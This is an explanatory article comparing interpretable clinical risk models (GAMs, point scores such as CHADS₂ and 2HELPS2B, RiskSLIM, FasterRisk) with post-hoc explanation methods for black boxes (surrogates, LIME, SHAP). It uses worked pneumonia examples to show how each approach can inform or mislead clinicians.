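# Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations in high-stakes medical prediction

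## What separates an interpretable model from an explained black box?

Medical prediction models estimate how likely a patient is to die, get worse or return to hospital. Doctors have long used simple ones, often point scores that they can add up by hand. Machine learning, in which a computer derives the model from past patients' records, has added models so complex that nobody can follow them from input to output. Some developers restrict the model so that people can read it, while others leave it as it is and add a separate explanation afterwards. Researchers disagree about which approach a hospital should accept when a wrong prediction can lead to a patient's death, and some think careful testing matters more than either.

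### One patient, two systems

A doctor in an emergency department has to decide whether to admit a woman with pneumonia or send her home. If her risk of dying is low, she can go home with antibiotics and call if she feels no better, but if it is high, she needs a hospital bed. Doctors shouldn't admit everyone, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542, or about one in nine, died.

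A *prediction model* estimates that risk from facts about the patient, called *features*. Caruana and colleagues had 46 features: age and medical history, measurements such as blood pressure, laboratory values such as blood urea nitrogen (high levels can mean kidney damage), and chest X-ray findings.

Suppose the woman is 86 and her diastolic blood pressure is very low. (She is invented, but the points come from Caruana and colleagues' model.) An interpretable model of this type shows the doctor a sum that starts at about −2.2, which corresponds to an average risk of roughly 10%. Her age adds 0.35 and her blood pressure adds about 1. If nothing else about her changes the total, it comes to −0.85, which a fixed formula converts into a 30% risk of death. The doctor can see that blood pressure accounts for most of the increase. If she suspects that the cuff was badly fitted, she can subtract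 that point and find that the risk falls to about 14%.

An interpretable scoring model calculates a patient's risk, say 30%, from the points it displays. A black box shows only the 30%. An added explanation might list blood pressure as a large effect and age as a smaller one. On a screen, this list can look almost identical to the interpretable model's points, but a second program produced it after the prediction, and the black box may have reached 30% in a way the list does not show.

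### The vocabulary

An *interpretable model* is one whose form its developers have constrained so that people can follow how it computes each prediction, as the doctor did with the sum above. A *black box* is a model people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, like a deep neural network that reads X-rays, or because it is secret, like a risk score whose vendor will not publish the formula. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She notes that a secret model may be simple, and gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner released it.

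A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's prediction, produced by a separate method after training. The list under the woman's 30% is one example. Another is a heat map laid over a chest X-ray to mark the regions that supposedly influenced the result.

The usual measure of a model's performance is the *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The pneumonia model reached 0.857, so given a patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 86 times in 100. Models in actual use can do much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites a deployed sepsis model that scored only 0.63 in an external validation.

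A model with a high AUC can still be unsafe. In a set of lecture slides, Caruana (2017) argues that doctors should not use a hospital model on patients, even one with an AUC of 0.95, until a human expert has understood it and can edit it. One reason for his caution was that models trained on pneumonia records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, a pattern that arose because hospitals had treated asthmatics so aggressively.

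Explanations need their own measures, such as *fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. When the explanation is itself a small model, researchers often measure fidelity as the rate at which the two models agree. Rudin points out that a high rate can give little assurance. If a simple stand-in agrees with the pneumonia model on 90% of patients, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the doctor cannot tell which group her patient belongs to. The explanation can also be wrong where the two models agree, because they may use different information. If a black box uses age and its stand-in uses "admitted from a nursing home" instead, they would agree on many patients. The doctor would then read that admission from a nursing home raised the risk, even though the black box never used it.

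*Plausibility* is how reasonable an explanation looks to its reader. A heat map that highlights the infected part of the lung is plausible whether or not the model used that part. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge an explanation's fidelity by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Their paper is about language software, but its distinctions apply equally to medicine. By their argument, doctors who rate an explanation as good are rating its plausibility.

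The remaining terms describe what the doctor does with the advice. *Over-reliance* is accepting a model's advice when it is wrong: the model puts a dying patient at low risk and the doctor sends him home. *Under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an AI system's accurate diagnosis, leading to preventable deaths. Trust is different from both because it is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. They also explain why good results do not prove good judgement. A doctor who accepts every output of a model that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without showing that she can spot the model's errors.

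Automation bias is one habit that leads to over-reliance. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, use the term for the general tendency to over-rely on automation. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it more exactly as clinicians accepting the system's guidance and no longer looking for confirming evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine classes a case as normal. In the emergency department, for example, a doctor who sees "low risk" might not take the blood pressure again.

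### The dispute over "interpretable"

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a model interpretable. Rudin defines it mostly by the model's form, which must be constrained so that the model is useful to someone or reflects what people know about the field. A developer might require that predicted risk never falls as a fever rises, that each feature adds a separate amount to the prediction, or that the model uses only a few features, since people can keep about seven things in mind at once. Rudin does not think one definition can work for every field, because a short list of features helps in some and not in others. She also allows for a range of models, from those a reader can understand completely to those with only one or two light constraints.

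Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, accept that medicine needs constraints of this kind. They object that the definition assumes a reader with technical and medical training but leaves that assumption unstated. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, all of them visible, but nobody can take in a tree with hundreds of branches. People can misread small trees too. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment in which people asked to name a tree's most important feature tended to pick the one at the top, which is not always the most important. They therefore want developers to ask "Explainable to whom and in what situation?" before calling a model interpretable.

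The work of Caruana and colleagues partly supports Sokol and Vogt's view that processing a model after training to make it readable blurs the line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation. Caruana's team built a pneumonia model with 56 terms, all of which a doctor with some patience could scroll through. Their second model, which has the same form and predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read through. They therefore sort the terms for each patient by how much each one raises or lowers that patient's risk, which often leaves fewer than 100 that matter. This makes the model readable for one patient at a time, but only because a program has processed it after training.

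Interpretable models and explained black boxes still differ in where the information comes from. A list read directly from a model's own terms is true of that model, even if an algorithm compiled it later, whereas a list from a separate stand-in model may not be. This seems the more useful distinction because it doesn't depend on the model's size or on who is reading.

Others have tried to turn the reader into part of a formal definition. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, write *m* for the model, *h* for the user's own reasoning and *τ* for a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

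τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

A model is interpretable to a doctor if two ways of reaching an answer always agree. In the first, the model computes its answer for a patient and the doctor translates that answer into her own terms. In the second, she translates the patient's data first and works out the answer herself. A model may therefore be interpretable to a cardiologist but not to the patient, and it may be partly interpretable if the two answers agree for only some patients. Nobody can check this agreement by testing every possible patient, because even if all 46 pneumonia features were yes-or-no questions, there would be about 70 trillion combinations. Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for ways to compress the inputs into a few concepts that model and user share.

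The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) observes that "interpretable" has no agreed exact definition, but that its rough meaning is not in dispute. Few people would call a thousand combined decision trees interpretable, or a five-item score opaque. The problems arise with models between these extremes, and with developers who offer the label as an assurance. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that developers still have to prove. They mention attention mechanisms, which weight some parts of a neural network's input more than others. Researchers had taken those weights for a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflected the network's reasoning.

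### Who wants the explanation, and for what

A developer who audits a model before release wants to understand the whole model. She looks for patterns that would harm patients across thousands of cases, and she has the data and time to investigate anything odd. In the pneumonia model, for instance, risk jumps at age 86. The jump might reflect how doctors treat the very old or be an accident of the sample, and Caruana and colleagues suggest retraining on other data to find out. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, claim that developers discard the vast majority of models before the test phase because explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible, though they give no figures.

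A doctor in the emergency department wants to know whether a particular prediction is right for her patient. An odd jump in a model's curve at age 86 is of little use to her unless the patient is that age. The patient wants a reason in plain words that she can question, and a regulator wants to know whether the hospital or the manufacturer can account for the decision. Rudin notes that it is unclear whether explanations required under European data protection law have to be accurate.

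Success in one of these uses is little evidence of success in the others. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when its prediction is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. Yet every explanation is false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the prediction. A hospital could run a trial of a similar system, find that its doctors made fewer mistakes, and still have no true explanation to give a patient who asked for the reasons behind a prediction.

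Ghassemi and colleagues, who criticize medical explanation methods, argue that explanations can be useful to an auditor who reads thousands of them without being useful to a doctor who reads just one. Cinà and colleagues, who report this view, dispute it for patient records, because a single feature such as blood glucose means something to a clinician in a way that a single pixel does not.

Who took part in an experiment also matters. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. Results from novices are a weak guide to what an experienced physician will do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) recommends that researchers name the audience for their work and the decisions it should support. Without that information, a reader cannot tell what a positive result is evidence for.

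### The three positions

Rudin and her supporters argue that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and that nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs as well. Cinà and colleagues argue that black boxes have a place in medicine as long as developers keep working to explain them, because clinical trials alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. Advocates of testing argue that trials should determine whether a model is fit for use, and that a model shown to help patients can stay opaque, just as doctors prescribe effective drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

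## How does an interpretable risk model work, and what can its readers see?

The risk calculation for the 86-year-old woman came from a *generalized additive model*, or GAM. A model of this kind has one curve for each feature. It reads the patient's value off each curve and adds up the results. Caruana and colleagues write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j, fⱼ is the curve for that feature, and β₀ is a baseline that all patients share. E[y] is the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, this is the probability p that it occurs. The function g converts that probability into *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)), because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 while log-odds can take any value. Log-odds of 0 mean a risk of 50%, −1 means 27%, −2 means 12% and −3 means about 5%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about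 2.7 for any patient.

Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Straight lines fit many medical measurements badly, because very low and very high values can both be dangerous. In the pneumonia model, the temperature curve is low between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below that range, and much higher above 40.5°C. A doctor can compare that shape with what she knows about fever without understanding the algorithm that produced it.

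Some features matter in combination, so Caruana's team used an extended version, the GA2M, which adds terms for selected pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Readers see each pair of features as a coloured grid with one feature on each axis. The grid for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients and a lower risk for people who get cancer later in life. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age as usual. Separate curves for age and cancer could not show this difference, because age would then have the same effect on everyone.

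### Fitting the curves

Statisticians often fit GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves joined from short pieces. Caruana and colleagues used very small decision trees instead. The program takes one feature, such as age, splits the patients into a few age ranges, and moves the score for each range up or down to bring the predictions closer to the recorded deaths. It then does the same for the next feature, fitting the remaining error, and cycles through all the features many times. This method is called *boosting*. Since each tree uses a single feature, the age trees add up to one age curve with many small steps. The program repeats the process on 100 random resamples of the patients and averages the results. Where the 100 curves differ widely, the graph has wide error bars.

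The program adds pairs of features last. It freezes the single-feature curves, calculates the remaining error, and ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features by how well they fit that error. The model keeps ten pairs, chosen through tests on held-out patients, which bring it to 56 terms with the single features. Microsoft distributes free software for fitting such models, which it calls *explainable boosting machines* (EBMs). In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a set of slides from his work at Microsoft, Caruana urges people in healthcare to use EBMs instead of logistic regression.

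Trees pick up details that splines smooth away, such as a small jump in the age curve at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain it, since retiring can change people's health insurance and how early they seek care. Like the jump at 86, it could also be an accident of the sample.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large multi-institution project tested machine learning on pneumonia. The researchers planned a clinical trial in which a model would predict each patient's risk before admission. Neural networks were the most accurate, so they were strong candidates for the trial.

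The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules, which were less accurate but readable. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death, the pattern behind Caruana's caution. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this aggressive treatment produced the pattern. A model that used it to decide who needed a hospital bed could send asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

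The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, but they decided against the networks because they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have noticed. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

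Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their GA2M to one of the project's datasets and found the asthma effect again, this time visible as a negative term in the model. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana later added heart disease and an obstructed airway. These discoveries are better evidence for readable models than the asthma term, which everyone already knew to look for. The explanation for them is still a guess. Caruana's team suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain get earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone changed the terms.

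### Editing the model by hand

Suppose an 86-year-old man has pneumonia and asthma, and all his other features are neutral. The baseline is −2.1, which corresponds to the 10.86% death rate in the data. His age adds 0.35, as in the fitted model. His asthma subtracts 0.30, a value invented for this example.

| | Model as fitted | Asthma term removed | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.10 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
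| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total log-odds | −2.05 | −1.75 | −1.45 |
| Risk of death | 11% | 15% | 19% |

Developers can remove a term without disturbing the rest of the model because the program centres every curve to average zero over the training patients. They can also redraw the term's curve, as in the last column. They can't tell from the records which version is right, because the records contain too little about what happens to asthmatics who get ordinary care. With the term removed, the model treats the man as if asthma made no difference, although Caruana and colleagues believe that untreated asthmatics face a much higher risk. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the new value.

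A standard accuracy test won't help with that choice either. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same treatment, so the uncorrected model predicts their deaths better than the corrected one. Caruana therefore argues that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The uncorrected model suits a health insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

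Caruana also advises developers to leave suspect features in the model during training and edit them afterwards. If a developer deletes asthma before training, the model can learn part of the same effect from related features such as wheezing, which makes the error harder to find.

### Scores that people can add up

A doctor needs a computer to use a model with 56 terms, but many hospital scores require only addition. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9% at a total of 0 to 18.2% at a total of 6. Such a score is a very simple GAM in which each curve is a single step.

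A panel of experts chose the items and points for CHADS₂ (Ustun and Rudin, 2016, *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*). Other developers fit a logistic regression and round its weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this goes wrong, in which weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three features drop out of the score, although their weights add up to about as much as the second feature's. The original weights were already too small, because developers usually get a short list of features by shrinking all the weights towards zero.

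Ustun and Rudin developed a method called RiskSLIM that searches for the whole-number points directly. It looks for the score that minimizes

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of items),

where n is the number of patients, sᵢ is the total score of patient i, and yᵢ is +1 if that patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part is a penalty for poor predictions, which grows when a patient who had the outcome gets a low score or a patient who did not gets a high one. The second part charges a fixed price, C₀, for each item, so an item stays only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs. The points have to be small whole numbers, for example between −5 and 5.

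Developers can add requirements, such as a limit of three age cut-offs. When the search finishes, RiskSLIM can prove that no other score meeting the requirements has a lower total penalty on the training data. If the best score still predicts badly, the developer knows that the requirements are too strict and that the search didn't fail. The proof takes computing time because a program can't adjust whole numbers gradually. In one test with 50,000 artificial records and 20 features, a standard algorithm still had a poor score after six hours. RiskSLIM's algorithm found a good score in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

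FasterRisk does not prove that its score is the best possible, and it finishes within minutes. It builds a short model by adding one feature at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. It then collects other short models that use different features and fit almost as well. Before rounding, it multiplies each model's weights by various constants. Doubling the six weights above and rounding them would give 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which preserves more of the differences between them. The program rounds one weight at a time, checking the effect on the predictions. It also adjusts the table that converts points into risk to account for the multiplication.

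Liu and colleagues show two of the resulting scores for judging whether a breast lesion is cancerous. Both use an irregular shape, two features of the lesion's margin, and an age of 60 or over. The first also subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the second adds one point for an age of 45 or over. Their AUCs on test patients are almost the same, at 0.853 and 0.859. Yet for a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion and a clearly defined margin, the first gives a 6.0% risk of cancer and the second 9.7%. Reading every point of either score would not show her or her doctor that an equally good score gives a different risk.

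### A seizure score in intensive care

Some critically ill patients have seizures without visible convulsions, which doctors can detect only by recording the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG). *2HELPS2B*, a score that Struck and colleagues developed with RiskSLIM, estimates the risk of such seizures from an initial recording. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, list its items:

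| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be part of a seizure | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Additional rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A history of seizures | 1 |

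A score of 0 means a risk below 5%, and the recommended minimum monitoring time is 1 hour. A score of 1 means a risk of about 12% and a minimum of 12 hours, and a score of 2 or more means a risk over 25% and a minimum of 24 hours. The length of monitoring matters because, as *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* points out, long recordings are expensive and uncomfortable, and monitoring one patient can prevent another from being monitored.

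Hsiao and colleagues tested the score on 670 routine recordings from an intensive care unit in Taiwan, most of them only 20 to 30 minutes long. Seizures followed within 24 hours in 12% of cases with a score of 1 and in all five cases with a score of 4 or more. These results probably overstate how well the score works. Doctors had ordered 259 of the recordings to investigate suspected seizures, and a history of seizures was the most common item on the score, so the test partly showed that patients who have had seizures tend to have more.

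Such a short score is also easy to use for purposes it wasn't developed for. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the score relates to patients' chances of waking up or dying, and cautions that measures used for such predictions need careful validation. A doctor can't tell from the points alone whether they are right for a new purpose.

### What the terms leave out

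Readers can easily mistake a term in the model for a cause. Caruana and colleagues describe a patient with a 93% predicted risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. The six terms that raised the prediction most were all drugs, several of them for chemotherapy, but the drugs may not have caused the risk. A doctor might conclude that the patient has a cancer that is responding poorly to treatment, but that explanation would be her own, because the model contains only the association between high doses and readmission.

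The curves also depend on which other features are in the model, so adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the remaining curves. If two features tend to occur together, the program can divide their effect between them in different ways. A feature that matters may therefore have a flat curve because another feature's curve already includes its effect.

Missing measurements can distort a curve too. In the pneumonia data, a value of 0 often meant that nobody had taken the measurement or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model gave a lower risk to patients with a blood urea nitrogen of 0, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a 0, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The graph still shows a line across that range. If another hospital entered a normal pulse of 80, the model would score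 it using a part of the curve that is not based on any patients. Caruana advises giving missing values their own code, so the model treats them separately from real measurements. The readable curve exposed the heart-rate problem, but someone had to go back to the records to explain it.

Even if every curve is sound, a reader may struggle to keep dozens of them in mind. If a model has fewer than about 50 terms, Caruana and colleagues would show them to experts in a familiar medical order. They would sort the terms of a larger model by importance, but they found no single best measure of importance, so the order depends partly on the developer's choice. Rudin favours models with few features partly because readers can then see how the features work together. Someone who checks 56 terms one at a time may approve each one and still have little idea which combinations of ordinary findings lead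 to a high risk.

### Recent clinical models

Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals use an 18-item score every shift to judge which patients are likely to fall. Experts chose the points for each item. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) kept the items and cut-offs but fitted new weights to about 34,000 hospital stays. They did not allow any item to lower the risk, and within categories such as age, they required a more serious level to count for at least as much as a milder one. The AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.90 with no new information about the patients. However, the new weights include fractions, so they are harder to add up by hand.

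A fall in the six months before admission used to be worth 5 points and is now worth 0, probably because of how the researchers defined risk. Falls occurred in only 498 of 54,207 stays, so the researchers mostly classed patients as high-risk if staff had given them many intensive preventive measures, such as bed alarms or constant observation. Once the other items were known, an earlier fall apparently did not help predict who received these measures. People who have fallen before may still be more likely to fall again. As in the asthma case, decisions about care had shaped the data.

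The results for actual falls are mixed. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also tested a version that used extra information from patients' records. It rated 249 of the 498 stays with a fall as high-risk, compared with 183 under the old score. But it also rated 12,922 stays without a fall as high-risk, up from 7,115. Some of those patients may have avoided falling because of the preventive care, so the extra warnings were not all necessarily mistakes.

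Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, used a large language model to write a readable prediction model. The language model receives a statistical summary of the training data and its own notes on what medical knowledge suggests about each feature. From these it writes a short Python program made up of if-then rules or points. It then makes small changes based on examples of patients the program got wrong. The version that does best on a separate group of patients becomes the final model. The final model makes predictions without the language model, so a doctor who reads code can follow every step of a prediction.

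The method did best with very little data. Trained on ten people's records, it predicted depression from blood measurements with an F1 score of 0.623, compared with 0.411 for CORELS, an older method for finding short lists of rules. F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Half the test patients had depression, so a program that flagged everyone would have scored 0.667, higher than either method. In another test on the depression data, with more training records, rules written by GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 of seven language-model set-ups, at 0.664, but correctly cleared only 19% of the people without depression.

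Each branch of these programs has a comment giving a medical reason for the rule. Xu and colleagues automatically check that the code has valid syntax and loads properly, but these checks don't show that the medical reasons are correct. A doctor can trust that the program computes the rule as written, but a language model wrote the justification in the comment, so she has to judge it from her own medical knowledge.

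## How do post-hoc explanation methods work?

Post-hoc methods try to find out what affects a black box's predictions, usually by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. A doctor can read the effect of asthma directly from an additive model, while a black box has no readable terms. Methods differ in what they change and how they summarize the results, so two methods can explain the same prediction differently.

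An invented example with two features, fever and confusion, is small enough to show how this happens. Suppose two black boxes estimate the risk of dying from pneumonia:

| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 5% | 5% |
| Fever only | 10% | 25% |
| Confusion only | 10% | 25% |
| Both | 45% | 45% |

In model A, fever and confusion are dangerous mainly in combination. In model B, each adds 20 points whether or not the other is present. Neither model needs an explanation method, because the table already shows its output for every combination of inputs. A real black box has far too many combinations to list in a table.

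### Surrogate models

Developers use a surrogate model to explain how the black box makes predictions for patients in general. They run the black box on many patients and fit a simple model to its predictions rather than to the patients' actual outcomes.

Suppose a hospital flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. Model A flags only patients with both fever and confusion, so a decision tree that checks for fever and then confusion reproduces its flags exactly. A tree that checks only for fever would wrongly suggest that model A also flags patients who have a fever without confusion. The developer has to choose the surrogate's form and size, and which patients to compare the two models on. A bigger surrogate usually matches the model more closely but is harder to read.

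Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted a surrogate tree to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The forest used 384 features from patients' records to classify their risk of type 2 diabetes as high or low, but it performed badly, with an F1 score of 0.24. The data came from only 578 patients, too few to fit a detailed tree, so their method generated artificial patients who resembled the real ones and used the forest to classify them.

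The resulting tree showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a low risk of diabetes for those with nail fungus or one of several other diagnoses. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that the patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing it. The records fit this explanation, since patients over 50 with high cholesterol had a higher risk if they had no earlier visit. An overall ranking of the forest's features would have hidden the pattern, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40.

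The program could have produced many other trees. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest, using 2,000 artificial patients for each split, pairs of trees shared an average of 52% of their questions. With 20,000 artificial patients per split, they shared 67%.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate to the model's predictions for cases close to a single patient's, showing which features matter for those predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* and gave the example of a model that predicts flu. The doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

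The program makes such a list in four steps. It creates variants of the patient by randomly switching features off, and it runs the black box on each variant. It then gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real patient. Finally, it fits a linear model with a limited number of features, choosing the coefficients that minimize

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

Here z is a variant, f(z) is the black box's prediction for it, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and π(z) is the variant's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the patient and σ, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly the weight falls as D increases.

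The user chooses σ, and the choice can change the answer. In model A, the patient with both fever and confusion has four possible versions: both features, fever only, confusion only and neither. If all four are weighted equally, the best linear model gives each feature 20 points. If the weights are 1 for the real patient, 0.5 for each version with one feature and 0.1 for the version with neither, each feature gets 29 points. As the weight on the version with neither feature approaches zero, the points for each feature approach 35. In model B, each feature gets 20 points whatever the value of σ, because model B is already linear.

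The user also chooses how many features to list and how many variants to create. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to the randomness of the variants, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists that randomness among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out. It therefore can't explain a prediction that depends on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. A model that responded to the overall brightness of an X-ray would cause the same problem.

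### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between a patient's prediction and an average prediction and divides it among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint cost among the people who caused it.

In the example, model A predicts a risk of 45% for the patient with both features and 5% for a patient with neither. SHAP divides the difference of 40 percentage points between the features by adding them one at a time, in both orders. If fever comes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 10%, and confusion then raises it to 45%, so fever gets 5 points and confusion gets 35. If confusion comes first, it gets 5 points and fever gets 35. SHAP averages the two results, so each feature gets 20 points.

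With more features, the calculation covers every possible order. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the prediction when the model is given only the features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which those in S, and no others, come before i. The second bracket is how much the prediction changes when feature i is added to S. With two features, both fractions are ½, so fever's share is ½ × 5 + ½ × 35 = 20.

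Model B gives the same result because each feature adds 20 points in either order. The two explanations for this patient are therefore identical, "fever +20, confusion +20", although the models' estimates differ by 15 points for a patient with only one of the features. If this patient's confusion clears, model A's estimate falls by 35 points and model B's by 20. The interpretable GA2M would show the combined effect as a separate term, whereas a list with one number per feature splits the effect between the features.

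Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only shares of this additive kind that meet three requirements. The shares must add up to the prediction, and a feature marked as absent must get nothing. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, its share must not fall. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first and third requirements. In the example with equal weights, its linear model predicts 37.5% for the patient instead of 45%.

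Exact calculation is rarely practical, because every added feature doubles the number of groups. A common version, Kernel SHAP, uses a sample of the groups and fits a linear model as LIME does, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to produce Shapley values. It can still be slow. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* that explaining a hospital mortality model's predictions for 137,778 patients would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. At about eight seconds per patient, SHAP's slowness would matter more to a developer auditing the whole model than to a doctor with one patient.

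### The choice of baseline

A patient can have no fever, as in the example, but every patient has a blood pressure, and most models cannot run with a value missing. SHAP therefore fills in "absent" features with values from a set of other patients, called the *background data*. The average prediction for these patients is the baseline from which SHAP counts each feature's share.

For the 86-year-old woman with pneumonia, age added 0.35 to the log-odds. SHAP would give the same figure if the background were all the training patients and the model had no paired terms. If the background contained only 86-year-olds, SHAP would give age a value of zero, because she is the same age as everyone in the comparison. Her predicted risk is the same with either background. As *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out, the explanation is always a contrast with the background, so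 readers need to know which patients the background includes.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses the example of a model that adds up its inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, the inputs' shares are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random points between 0 and 10, the shares are about −3.9, −3.2, −2.3 and −0.9, because every input is below the background average. Both sets correctly give the total of 10 when added to the model's average output on their background, but in the second set the largest input has the share closest to zero.

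Developers must also decide how to fill in features that are related to each other. One method averages over patients who match the patient being explained on the features already known. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) applied this method to a diabetes model that used only three of ten available features, and it also gave credit to the seven unused ones. This can happen because knowing an unused feature, such as a cholesterol value, narrows the comparison to patients who may also have a different body mass index, which the model does use. An auditor checking that a model ignores race could therefore wrongly conclude that it uses race.

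The alternative is to fill in each absent feature while ignoring the values of the known ones. Features the model doesn't use then receive no credit, but the program may test the model on impossible patients, such as a pregnant 86-year-old. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that with so many versions in use, the proof of a unique answer is no longer meaningful.

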